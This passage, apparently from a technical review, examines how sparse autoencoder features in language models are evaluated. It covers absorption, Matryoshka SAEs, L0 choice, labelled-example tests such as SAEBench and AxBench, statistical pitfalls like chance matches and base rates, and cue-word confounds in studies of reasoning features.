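Dvořák published the audit on his own blog with code and a technical report, without peer review. He notes that the projection result is only slightly above its control, with overlapping 95% intervals, and that capitalisation was the only non-spelling property with enough data, since the others had between 9 and 33 tokens. He also notes that all the SAEs came from GemmaScope and that he has no example of the projection metric causing a practical error. The audit is a good reason to check the metric on more properties, but one property is too little to show that the metric generally over-reports. A broader audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin,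 2026), left out absorption because it examined only measures of overall SAE quality.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues train several dictionaries at once, each containing all the features of the smaller ones. Every dictionary has to rebuild the hidden state by itself, so the reconstruction loss is a sum over the nested sizes *n*:

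$$\sum_{n} \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(n)}\|^2$$

Here **x̂**⁽ⁿ⁾ is the reconstruction from the first *n* features only.

In the maths example, suppose a small dictionary contains the maths feature but not the algebra feature. On an algebra text, the hidden state is **m** + **a**. If the maths feature fires, the small dictionary misses only **a**, for a squared error of 1. If the maths feature is silent, the error is 2. Training therefore penalises absorption, even though the full dictionary could reconstruct the hidden state perfectly either way. The extra terms discourage absorption only if the general feature first appears in a smaller dictionary than the specific one.

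Bussmann and colleagues found absorption in ordinary SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, general features in an ordinary SAE stopped firing in the same way, while those in a Matryoshka SAE stayed active.

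In the SAEBench comparison on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption of seven designs at a width of about 65,000. Absorption generally worsened with width in the other designs but not in Matryoshka SAEs. However, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations somewhat less accurately and take modestly longer to train, and Karvonen and colleagues caution that their advantage may shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries. Less absorption also doesn't guarantee high sensitivity. Tian and colleagues report that sensitivity declines with width in Matryoshka SAEs too.

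Matryoshka SAEs also did best on four other SAEBench measures, but two of those measures may be unreliable. Both test whether removing a few features removes one concept and leaves others intact. Chanin found that scores on both could fall as an SAE trained for longer, which would imply that training made the SAE worse. This doesn't affect the absorption result, but it weakens the case that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better in general.

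*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has fewer features than there are concepts, it merges parts of correlated concepts into the same feature. The problem is worse in narrower SAEs. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow by design, so the paper proposes a modified version. Designers therefore have to balance this mixing against absorption, which wider dictionaries encourage.

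### Choosing the wrong L0

Too few active features can cause mixing even when the dictionary is wide enough. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data from five concepts, with an average of two present at a time. One concept tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 (average number of active features) of 2 learned all five correctly. The researchers then started an SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. During training, the features for the other four concepts each picked up part of the first concept's direction. When the first concept instead tended to be absent where the others were present, those features picked up a negative part of its direction.

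In a language model, this could put a negative "Harry Potter" component into a feature for French poetry, only because the two subjects rarely appear together. Artificially activating that feature would then also push the model away from Harry Potter.

SAEs are usually compared by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which can favour these mixed features. In a larger experiment with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared two SAEs restricted to an L0 of 5. The SAE that had learned mixed features had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while one built from the correct features had an error of 4.88, so a researcher using this comparison would reject the correct dictionary. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also caused mixing but left many features correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every feature.

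Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of mixing. Features that share parts of the same concepts point in more similar directions, so they calculated the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few SAE features also performed best at an L0 near 200.

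Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which is too low by this measure. The measure is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the best one, because the similarity can stay nearly flat over a wide range. There may be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some features in a Gemma SAE seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

The first-letter results suggest a lower range. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones, though the best L0 varied by letter. The studies used different SAE designs and tasks, so the figures don't directly contradict each other. But raising L0 to remedy absorption has a drawback, since in the first-letter test it reduced misses but increased false alarms.

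## Testing features against labelled examples

In the first-letter test, a program can look up the first letter of every word, so researchers can count both a feature's misses and its false alarms. They can do the same for other concepts if they have texts labelled for whether the concept is present. Because the labels don't depend on where the feature fires, researchers can estimate the feature's precision, sensitivity and false-positive rate from one test.

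### Choosing a feature and a threshold

A careful test has three steps:

1. Divide the texts into a selection set and a test set, keeping passages from the same document together.
2. On the selection set, compare features and thresholds, and keep the pair that does best by a stated rule.
3. On the test set, apply that feature and threshold unchanged, count the four outcomes, and report the three rates.

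A common rule is to keep the pair with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. F1 depends on how common the concept is, so the best threshold does too. In this invented example, 1,000 texts contain the concept and 10,000 do not.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | F1 on these texts | F1 if 1 text in 1,000 has the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 3% | 0.82 | 0.06 |
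| 2 | 75% | 0.4% | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.02% | 0.57 | 0.50 |

A threshold of 2 performs best on the selection set. In ordinary text, where the concept is much rarer, precision would be 16% at that threshold and 67% at a threshold of 5. A researcher building a detector for ordinary text should therefore weight the negatives to match the concept's base rate in that text before choosing a threshold.

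### Chance matches and sample size

The separate test set matters because an SAE offers so many features to choose from. Suppose a researcher has five texts with a concept and five without, and looks for a feature that fires on exactly the right five. If a feature fires on each text at random with probability *q*, it matches all ten labels with probability

$$q^5(1-q)^5$$

The probability that a feature matches every label by chance is largest at *q* = ½, where it equals 1/1,024. An SAE with 65,536 features with this *q* would contain about 64 that match every label by chance.

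Most features fire less often than that. At *q* = 0.1 the expected number of chance matches is 0.4, and at *q* = 0.01 it is about 0.000006. However, *q* is the rate per text, and a feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens is active in 72% of 128-token passages, so the expected number of chance matches is about 21.

A feature is more likely to match the labels by chance if the threshold can be chosen freely. There are 252 ways to pick five texts out of ten. If five of ten texts are positive and a feature has a different random activation on each text, it has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking all five positives above the other texts, so that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Among 65,536 such features, about 260 would rank the texts this way.

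Small samples can be even more misleading for real features than for features that fire at random. Five positive texts may share a length, format or source as well as the labelled content, and a feature that responds to one of these instead will match every label.

Confirming a low false-positive rate takes many negative examples. If the rate is 1%, a researcher needs 299 negatives for a 95% chance of seeing at least one false positive. If it is 0.1%, they need about 3,000. A researcher who sees no false positives in 3,000 negatives therefore cannot rule out a rate of about 0.1%, which is high enough to bring precision below half when the concept occurs in 1 text out of 1,000.

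Even this limit holds only if the researcher chose the feature without looking at those negatives. Out of 1,000 candidate features that each have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 50 would fire on none of the 3,000 negatives by chance. Estimating sensitivity usually takes fewer texts, because a rough figure is often enough. If a feature fires on 50 out of 100 positives, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

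### AUROC

Many studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Heap and colleagues used it for a judge's rankings. For a feature, it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher activation than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(f^+ > f^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(f^+ = f^-)$$

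A value of 0.5 is again chance level. Ties are common with SAE features because most activations are zero. If a feature is simply on or off, with sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *r*, the formula reduces to

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + s - r}{2}$$

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so a feature can have a high AUROC and very low precision. A feature that fires on 95% of positives and 15% of negatives has an AUROC of 0.90, but if the concept occurs in 1 in 1,000 texts, its precision is 0.6%. Another feature that fires on 40% of positives and no negatives has an AUROC of only 0.70, but its precision is 100%.

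With graded activations, raising the threshold can improve precision, but often at the expense of missing many more positives. Suppose that activations on positives and on negatives follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and the AUROC is 0.95. At the threshold that catches half of the positives, the false-positive rate is 1%. Precision is then 98% on a balanced test set, but 5% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Raising the threshold until precision at that base rate reaches 39% would mean missing 90% of the positives.

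### Board games with known positions

Hundreds of concepts in board games have labels that nobody would dispute, which is true of few concepts in ordinary language. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million games of Othello with random legal moves. The models were given only lists of moves, but a program can replay the moves to find the exact position at any point.

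The team defined a property for every kind of piece on every square, which gave 768 properties for chess and 128 for Othello. For chess, they also defined properties for strategic situations, such as a pin. They counted a feature as firing when its activation exceeded a fraction *t* of its maximum, and tried ten values of *t* from 0 to 0.9.

They used two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage is the highest F1 that any single feature achieved for each property, averaged over the properties. The best *t* was typically 0.2 or less. For board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find every feature that indicated a property with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a piece was on a square whenever any of the features for that piece and square fired, and computed the F1 of the predicted board.

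| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between the two scores suggests that individual features miss many cases that a group of features catches. A feature with perfect precision and an F1 of 0.48 would detect only 32% of cases. The linear probes show that almost all of the information is present in the hidden states, so the single features' misses come from how the SAE divides that information.

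The random network is a control for chance matches. Its SAE also has thousands of features and ten thresholds to choose from, but its best matches are poor. By contrast, automated interpretability scores for trained and random language models overlapped.

Both scores may be slightly too high. Coverage is defined using the best F1 over features and thresholds, without a separate test set, and the reconstruction formula uses the best threshold for each test position.

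Wider SAEs, with 8,192 features instead of 4,096, did better on both scores. This is compatible with the finding that average sensitivity declines with width in GemmaScope, because coverage uses only the best feature for each property on a fixed list. A larger dictionary can contain better matches for those properties even if its features are less sensitive on average. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the list themselves, so it may omit things the models represent.

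### Single-feature probing in SAEBench

Several of the same researchers included a labelled test on ordinary text in SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The tasks include identifying a person's profession from a biography, the sentiment of a product review, the language of a document, and the topic of a news story. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, all cut to 128 tokens.

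They average each feature's activation over the tokens of a text and choose the feature whose average differs most between positive and negative examples. Then they fit a logistic regression to that one feature, which amounts to choosing a threshold, and report its accuracy on the test texts. Averaging favours features that stay active through much of a text over features that activate on only one word. Using each feature's highest activation instead gave slightly lower accuracy.

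Every SAE did better than a baseline that used a single entry of the hidden state, which had an accuracy of 0.65 on Gemma 2 2B. But the SAEs' scores fell within a narrow range, which makes it hard to say which designs are better. Chanin measured how much of the variation is noise by running the test five times on the same GemmaScope SAE with different random seeds. The average accuracy was 0.722, and a single run of each of two SAEs can reliably separate them only if they differ by at least 0.035. A newer version with 113 datasets and a more careful way of fitting the classifier reduced that minimum difference to 0.004.

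Chanin also checked the test on artificial hidden states built from 16,384 known features. Across 35 SAEs, single-feature accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the decoder directions matched the true ones, but only 0.31 with how accurately the features fired. The second correlation is lower because the classifier can set a different threshold for each feature. Even many weak activations on irrelevant text don't lower single-feature accuracy if the threshold excludes them, but they are all false alarms for anyone who uses the feature with a threshold of zero.

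Accuracy can also give a misleading impression of precision, because at least 20% of the examples in each dataset are positive, while most concepts are far rarer in ordinary text.

A single entry of the hidden state is a weak baseline. According to Chanin, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression on the hidden states, including when labels were scarce or noisy and when the test text differed from the training text. Someone who already has labels for a concept may therefore get a better detector without an SAE.

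### Concept detection in AxBench

SAEBench looks for the best feature for a given concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether features detect the concepts in their own labels. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, taken from Neuronpedia's labels for GemmaScope features.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples by answering instructions in a way that included the concept. The negatives were ordinary answers from the Gemma model. The test set also included hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples.

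| Method | How it scores a text | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Direction from the average negative to the average positive hidden state | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Direction learned by a classifier | 0.940 |
| Prompting | A language model rates the concept's presence | 0.929 |
| SAE, feature chosen with training labels | Activation of the feature with the best training AUROC | 0.917 |
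| Bag of words | Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE, labelled feature | Activation of the feature that has the label | 0.695 |

If the labelled features were simply on or off, an AUROC of 0.695 would mean that they fired only 39 percentage points more often on positive examples than on negative ones. Using the training labels to choose features would raise this difference to 83 points. For many concepts, then, the SAE contained a much better detector than the feature with the matching label.

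Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result at least partly to Neuronpedia's automated labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B were trained on the base model but tested on the version tuned to follow instructions. This mismatch probably isn't the main cause, because the labelled features scored even lower on Gemma 2 9B, where the SAEs and model matched.

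A bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order and context, did almost as well as the best SAE features. Wu and colleagues say this baseline exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. An AUROC of 0.917 on these texts is therefore weak evidence that a feature detects anything beyond characteristic words.

Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negatives per concept, so that about 1% of the examples were positive, and compared F1 scores. The methods' ranking changed little, and SAEs still did poorly. For each method, they used the threshold that gave the highest F1. If they chose these thresholds using the test examples, the scores are somewhat too high, and the inflation could be noticeable with so few positives.

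The paper says in one place that a passage's score is the maximum of its token activations, and in another that it is the average. The choice matters most for features that fire only briefly.

### Delta selectivity

Low accuracy on a labelled test can be due to the SAE or to the language model, which may not represent the concept at that layer. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Delta Selectivity*, Doshi tries to separate these causes by comparing the SAE with the hidden states it encodes.

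The method trains two probes on a set of representations **z**. The task probe learns the real labels, and the control probe learns the same labels in shuffled order. Since shuffled labels contain no real pattern, the control probe can succeed only by memorising. Selectivity here has a narrower meaning than usual:

$$S(\mathbf{z}) = \text{Acc}_{\text{task}}(\mathbf{z}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}(\mathbf{z})$$

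Delta selectivity is the value for the SAE's activations **f**(**x**) minus the value for the hidden states **x**:

$$\Delta = S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})) - S(\mathbf{x})$$

(Doshi's text describes the subtraction in the opposite order, but the formula and results use this one.) A negative value should mean that the SAE has lost information about the concept.

Doshi applied the measure to TopK SAEs on every layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The 14 labels were facts about people named in the text, such as whether someone plays baseball, belongs to the Democratic Party or is alive.

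The probe uses all 32,768 or 65,536 of the SAE's activations at once, so the score is weak evidence about any single feature. Suppose a feature for athletes doesn't activate on any baseball players because another feature has absorbed them. The probe can add the two features together, so delta selectivity may stay close to zero.

Memorisation can also distort the comparison, because a probe trained on SAE activations has far more inputs than the 768 or 1,024 in the hidden state. In a hypothetical case, the task probe reaches 90% accuracy on the hidden states and 88% on the SAE activations, while the control probe reaches 52% and 60%. Delta selectivity is then (0.88 − 0.60) − (0.90 − 0.52) = −0.10, although the SAE's probe is only two percentage points less accurate on the real labels. A low value is therefore weaker evidence of poor reconstruction than Doshi suggests. A positive value may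 mean that the SAE has made information easier for a linear probe to use, but not that it has added any, because it computes its activations from the hidden state alone.

Across both models, the correlation between delta selectivity and reconstruction loss was only 5%. Doshi takes this as a sign that the measure adds something new, but a very noisy measure would give the same result. Correlations for individual labels ranged from −0.84 for party membership to 0.93 for baseball on Pythia-160M, and from −0.58 to 0.57 on Pythia-410M. A positive correlation means that the SAE seemed to preserve the concept better where it reconstructed the hidden state worse. The smaller model has only 12 layers, so correlations this strong could arise if both quantities tend to change with depth.

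### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, propose a score that does focus on single features. It asks how well the best feature classifies a labelled concept and how much the other features matter. In the project's code, the score is

$$\text{FMS} = a_0 \cdot \frac{M_{\text{local}} + M_{\text{global}}}{2}$$

Here *a*₀ is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best feature. The local term depends on how accuracy changes when the researchers remove features. The global term depends on how accuracy changes when they add more:

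$$M_{\text{global}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(a_j - a_0)$$

where *a*ⱼ is the accuracy at each stage as features accumulate. If the best feature alone is 80% accurate and additions raise this to 85%, 90% and 95%, the average gain is 0.10 and the global term is 0.90. With a local term of 0.5, the score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

This score is lower for a concept that several features share, whereas delta selectivity wouldn't reflect the sharing. However, the global term can't vary much. Since accuracy can't exceed 1, the term is always at least *a*₀, so a feature with 80% accuracy gets at least 0.80. Accuracy also needs balanced labels, because when only 10% of texts contain a concept, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time.

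*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes the need for outside labels as the main limitation of this score and proposes one that works without them. Researchers can apply such a score to far more features, but they can't use it to check whether a feature matches a particular concept.

### What labels cannot settle

Labels can be wrong, and even a few wrong labels matter when the false-positive rate is low. If 50 out of 10,000 supposed negatives actually contain the concept, a perfect feature will fire on all 50 and appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Researchers can catch some of these errors by rereading the false alarms, but some examples are hard to label because the boundary of the concept is unclear.

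Whoever writes the labels has to set that boundary. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini largely set it when it selected which related meanings fell outside a concept. Doshi's labels pose a different problem because they describe people rather than passages. A text can name a living actor without indicating that the person is alive, so a feature that responds to mentions of death might respond correctly to the text and still disagree with the label. A feature may also have a consistent boundary that differs from the annotators'. The test then measures the disagreement but doesn't show which boundary is more useful.

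A labelled test also doesn't show whether the language model uses the feature. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that a unit is monosemantic only if it corresponds to a single variable with a causal role in the model's computation, and if dividing it further would not improve the explanation. Under this definition, perfect precision and sensitivity are evidence that a feature is monosemantic but don't prove it, since the feature could track a concept that has no effect on the model's output.

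In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested each method on steering as well as detection. Steering means changing the model's hidden states to make it write about a concept, and a language model rated the results from 0 to 2. Choosing SAE features with the training labels greatly improved detection, but their average steering score was 0.157, slightly below the 0.165 for the original labelled features. Difference in means scored 0.239, and asking for the concept in a prompt scored 0.894. How well SAEs rank on steering is still disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses labelled text from Stack Exchange forums to argue that they can outperform simple baselines.

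*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared automated interpretability scores with steering scores across 90 SAEs on three models. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was about 0.30, so if two SAEs are picked at random, the one with the higher interpretability score also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared or reversed in those with an L0 above 500. It also disappeared when the researchers kept only the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions.

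These results use averages over SAEs and scores from a language-model judge, so they don't show how an individual feature's precision or sensitivity relates to steering. Steering is also an imperfect test of whether the model uses a feature. It shows what happens when researchers push the hidden state along the feature's direction, often much further than ordinary text would. Ablating the feature on ordinary text comes closer to showing whether the model relies on it.

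## Separating a concept from the words that usually signal it, 2025 to 2026

A feature can do well on a labelled test by responding to a word that usually accompanies the concept. Wang and colleagues use the example of backtracking, or revising a plan after an obstacle or new information. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but doesn't describe a change of plan.

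| | Contains "wait" | Does not contain "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| **Revises a plan** | "Wait, that road is closed, so we'll go back." | "The route is blocked; let's return and try another." |
| **Revises nothing** | "Please wait by the entrance." | "The entrance is on the left." |

Ordinary test sets contain mostly sentences like those in the top left and bottom right. A feature for backtracking and a feature for the word "wait" respond the same way to both, so only the other two kinds of sentence can distinguish them.

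In the written reasoning of language models, a concept is hard to separate from the words that signal it. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts phrases that signal a reversal, such as "hold on", "scratch that" and "I was wrong". "Wait" makes up 87% of the matches. With these matches as labels, a feature that fired on every "wait" and nothing else would have 100% precision and 87% sensitivity. The paper treats the count as a surface measure that has not yet been checked against hand labels.

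### A debiasing result that depended on gendered words

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) includes an experiment that seemed to show SAE features isolating a concept. The team trained a classifier to tell nurses' biographies from professors', using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. Its accuracy on balanced data was 63%, because it had learned to rely on gender. After the team removed 55 features that looked irrelevant to profession and did some further training, accuracy rose to 93%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data.

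Researchers who later repeated the experiment found that ten of the 55 features accounted for much of the effect. Those ten came from the embedding layer, where a hidden state depends only on the token and not on its context.

| Features removed | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 from the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 | 84.0% | 58.5% |

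These figures are from before any further training. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier does worst. The researchers also tried deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training text, without using an SAE. A classifier trained on an early layer reached 93.7%, but one trained on the original layer reached 86.5%.

The original result therefore doesn't show that the features represented gender as anything more than a set of words. This is mainly a problem with the task, because deleting a few words is enough to solve it. The same method might still remove a more abstract concept in a harder task.

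### Inserting words into unrelated text

Several teams had claimed to find features for reasoning by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features chosen this way. They required a genuine reasoning feature to fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, stay silent on unrelated text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and keep firing on rewordings that keep the same logic.

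To find candidates, they took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text. Each passage was 64 tokens long. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage and ranked the features by Cohen's *d*:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two average activations, and *s* is the pooled standard deviation. The 100 features with the highest *d* became the candidates. The main experiments used 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The models came from Google's Gemma 3 family, except for a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

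The candidates were not especially good detectors to begin with. Their average *d* was between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the combination. If activations were normally distributed, a *d* of 0.9 would mean that a random reasoning passage had a higher activation than a random Pile passage only 74% of the time. Which features became candidates also depended heavily on the dataset. For the same Gemma 3 model and layer, the two reasoning datasets shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features.

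For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short sequences on which it was most active, then inserted a few of them into Pile passages. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering them through the passage, and kept whichever had the largest effect. Adding up the results for all 14 combinations gives these totals:

| Effect of the inserted words | Cohen's *d* | Share of the 1,400 results |
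|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

In each combination, between 45% and 90% of candidate features showed at least a small effect. Some of these features' activations barely changed. At a *d* of 0.2, the threshold for a small effect, a passage with inserted words activates a feature more strongly than one without them only about 56% of the time. Results also varied by model, and in two older Gemma 2 models the inserted words had a large effect on only 1% to 8% of candidates and a negligible effect on 44% to 57%.

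In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, inserting the words into Pile passages closed 36% of the activation gap between those passages and real reasoning when measured by medians, and 94% when measured by averages. The median activation was 26 on Pile passages, 69 after insertion and 144 on reasoning. The averages were 417, 550 and 558, but a few very active features dominate them.

The insertion test can show that certain words are enough to raise a feature's activation, but not that the feature responds only to those words. A feature for backtracking might reasonably activate somewhat on "wait", because the word makes a change of plan more likely. The features whose activation did not rise when the words were inserted are therefore more interesting than those whose activation did.

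### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of the resistant features from each combination, 248 in all. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received the tokens and passages that most activated a feature and proposed a pattern that might explain them. It then wrote two kinds of test text:

- **False alarms:** text without reasoning that fits the proposed pattern. One counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning passages.
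- **Misses:** rewordings of reasoning passages that had strongly activated the feature. One counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five of each per round. The search ended when it had three valid examples of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified the feature based on all the evidence.

None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Another 117 features from Llama 3.1 8B and the Gemma 2 models also failed. Choosing candidates by AUROC or by how often they fired, instead of by Cohen's *d*, did not change the outcome.

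One feature seemed to track planning a solution, in sentences that said what the writer first needed to do, but it also activated on directions for reaching temple ruins through a jungle. Another feature activated on a step-by-step subtraction about a girl who gives away stickers, and on an account of someone filtering a colony's water supply. It did not activate when Gemini restated the sticker problem without "I", "first" or "need to".

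A feature can fail this test without being a bad detector, because the search looks for counterexamples without estimating how common they are. If a feature wrongly fired on only 10% of the texts that Gemini writes to provoke it, fifty attempts would still produce at least three false alarms 89% of the time. In practice, failures were more frequent. Among the 153 features for which the paper gives search lengths, 75% needed no more than two rounds, so at least three of every ten attempts of each kind usually succeeded. Running the same search on a feature known to be selective, such as the one for Arabic script, would help show whether any feature can pass.

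The verdicts also depend on what counts as reasoning. Several false alarms describe how to carry out a physical task, such as packing china by wrapping the plates separately and then filling the box. A reader could call that planning, which is a form of reasoning. Some of the rewordings, on the other hand, may no longer count as reasoning. The new version of the sticker problem describes the calculation instead of working through it, so a feature for working through a problem might correctly stay inactive.

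Earlier researchers had also cited steering as evidence that their features represented reasoning, because amplifying the features made models reason longer and more confidently. Ma and colleagues reply that amplifying a feature for "wait" would make the model write "wait" more often, which could prompt it to reconsider even if the feature represented only the word. In their small test, amplifying three candidate features never improved accuracy on two sets of difficult questions and usually lowered it, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. They used only one strength, twice each feature's maximum activation, and amplification that strong may simply have damaged the output.

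The researchers whose claims are in question do not appear to have published a reply. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a later paper, looks more closely at trigger words. It compares a model that reasons before answering with the same model answering directly, and classifies the tokens that activate its top 20 features by their function. Only 2.9% to 6.9% of these tokens fell in the reasoning category. The features could track reasoning across many different words, but they could equally track something else.

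Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations. They acknowledge that a feature may respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that many features may represent reasoning together.

### Why a sparse code may keep the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect features for cue words. They model the hidden state of a reasoning passage as

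$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v} + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here **v** is the direction for a cue that appears in every such passage. The vector **g** stands for everything that varies with the wording. It is random and spreads evenly over *n* other directions, so each of them gets a typical amount *b*/√*n*. The SAE is assumed to have a feature for every direction, which means that any loss must come from the sparsity penalty λ. Under that penalty, the best code for a component of size *x* is

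$$z = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\max\left(|x| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right)$$

Every component shrinks by λ/2, and those smaller than λ/2 disappear. Suppose *a* = *b* = 1 and λ = 0.2. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.9. If the rest spreads over 100 directions, each component is typically about 0.1, and the code keeps 15% of their combined squared size. If it spreads over 900 directions, each component is typically about 0.03, and the code keeps 0.04%. A similar result holds for TopK SAEs.

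This differs from absorption, because the cue survives simply by being concentrated in one direction.

The argument assumes that reasoning passages have only the cue in common. If all backtracking passages also shared a direction for revising a plan, the sparse code would retain that direction as easily as the one for "wait". Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, and it cannot be used to determine whether such a direction exists.

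### Cue-free recall and cue-only rejection

A paired test by Wang and colleagues measures how often a feature succeeds when a concept and the words that usually signal it do not appear together. The test covers backtracking, causal mechanism, planning, conditional assumption and induction. For each of these five relations, the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 original passages, and the team kept 100 of them for the final test.

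They chose one feature per relation from each SAE. They scored each candidate by the share of the relation's passages that activated it, minus its highest activation rate on any other relation or on the Pile. They then set a cutoff that the feature exceeded on no more than 5% of 208 Pile documents, and kept both the feature and the cutoff fixed from then on.

For every final test passage, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote two new ones:

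1. The **cue-free** passage keeps the relation and the broad topic but uses new wording, without the usual cue words or close equivalents. *Cue-free recall* is the share of these passages that the feature detects.
2. The **cue-only** passage keeps the topic and some of the trigger words but drops the relation. *Cue-only rejection* is the share of these passages that the feature does not detect.

Their mean, which Wang and colleagues call reasoning generalization, is

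$$G = \frac{R_{\text{free}} + Q_{\text{only}}}{2} = \frac{1 + R_{\text{free}} - F_{\text{only}}}{2}$$

where *F* is the share of cue-only passages that the feature wrongly detects. The right-hand form is the AUROC of an on/off detector, with cue-free passages as the positives and cue-only passages as the negatives. A feature that never fires scores 50%, as does one that always fires. A feature that detects only the cue words scores zero.

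For backtracking, the feature from a Mean-Chunk SAE, which encodes the average hidden state of a whole passage, had a cue-free recall of 66%. The features from the BatchTopK and Temporal SAEs, which encode single tokens, both had recall below 5%, no better than the rate at which the cutoff allows a feature to fire on unrelated Pile documents. With 100 passages, the 95% interval for the Mean-Chunk figure is about 56% to 75%, so chance cannot explain the difference.

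Averaged over the five relations, *G* was 46.6% for BatchTopK and 25.9% for Temporal, both lower than a feature that never fires would score. Temporal's figure implies its features detected cue-only passages 48 percentage points more often than cue-free ones. Yet Temporal had the highest recall of any design on the original passages, so a test limited to those passages would have favoured the SAE whose features relied most on cues. Three versions of a design that combines Mean-Chunk's objective with predicting a neighbouring passage scored between 59.2% and 64.0%.

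The Mean-Chunk result also shows that backtracking passages with different wording share something a single feature can detect, contrary to the assumption in the mathematical model. The result doesn't contradict the experiments by Ma and colleagues, who tested SAEs that encode one token at a time.

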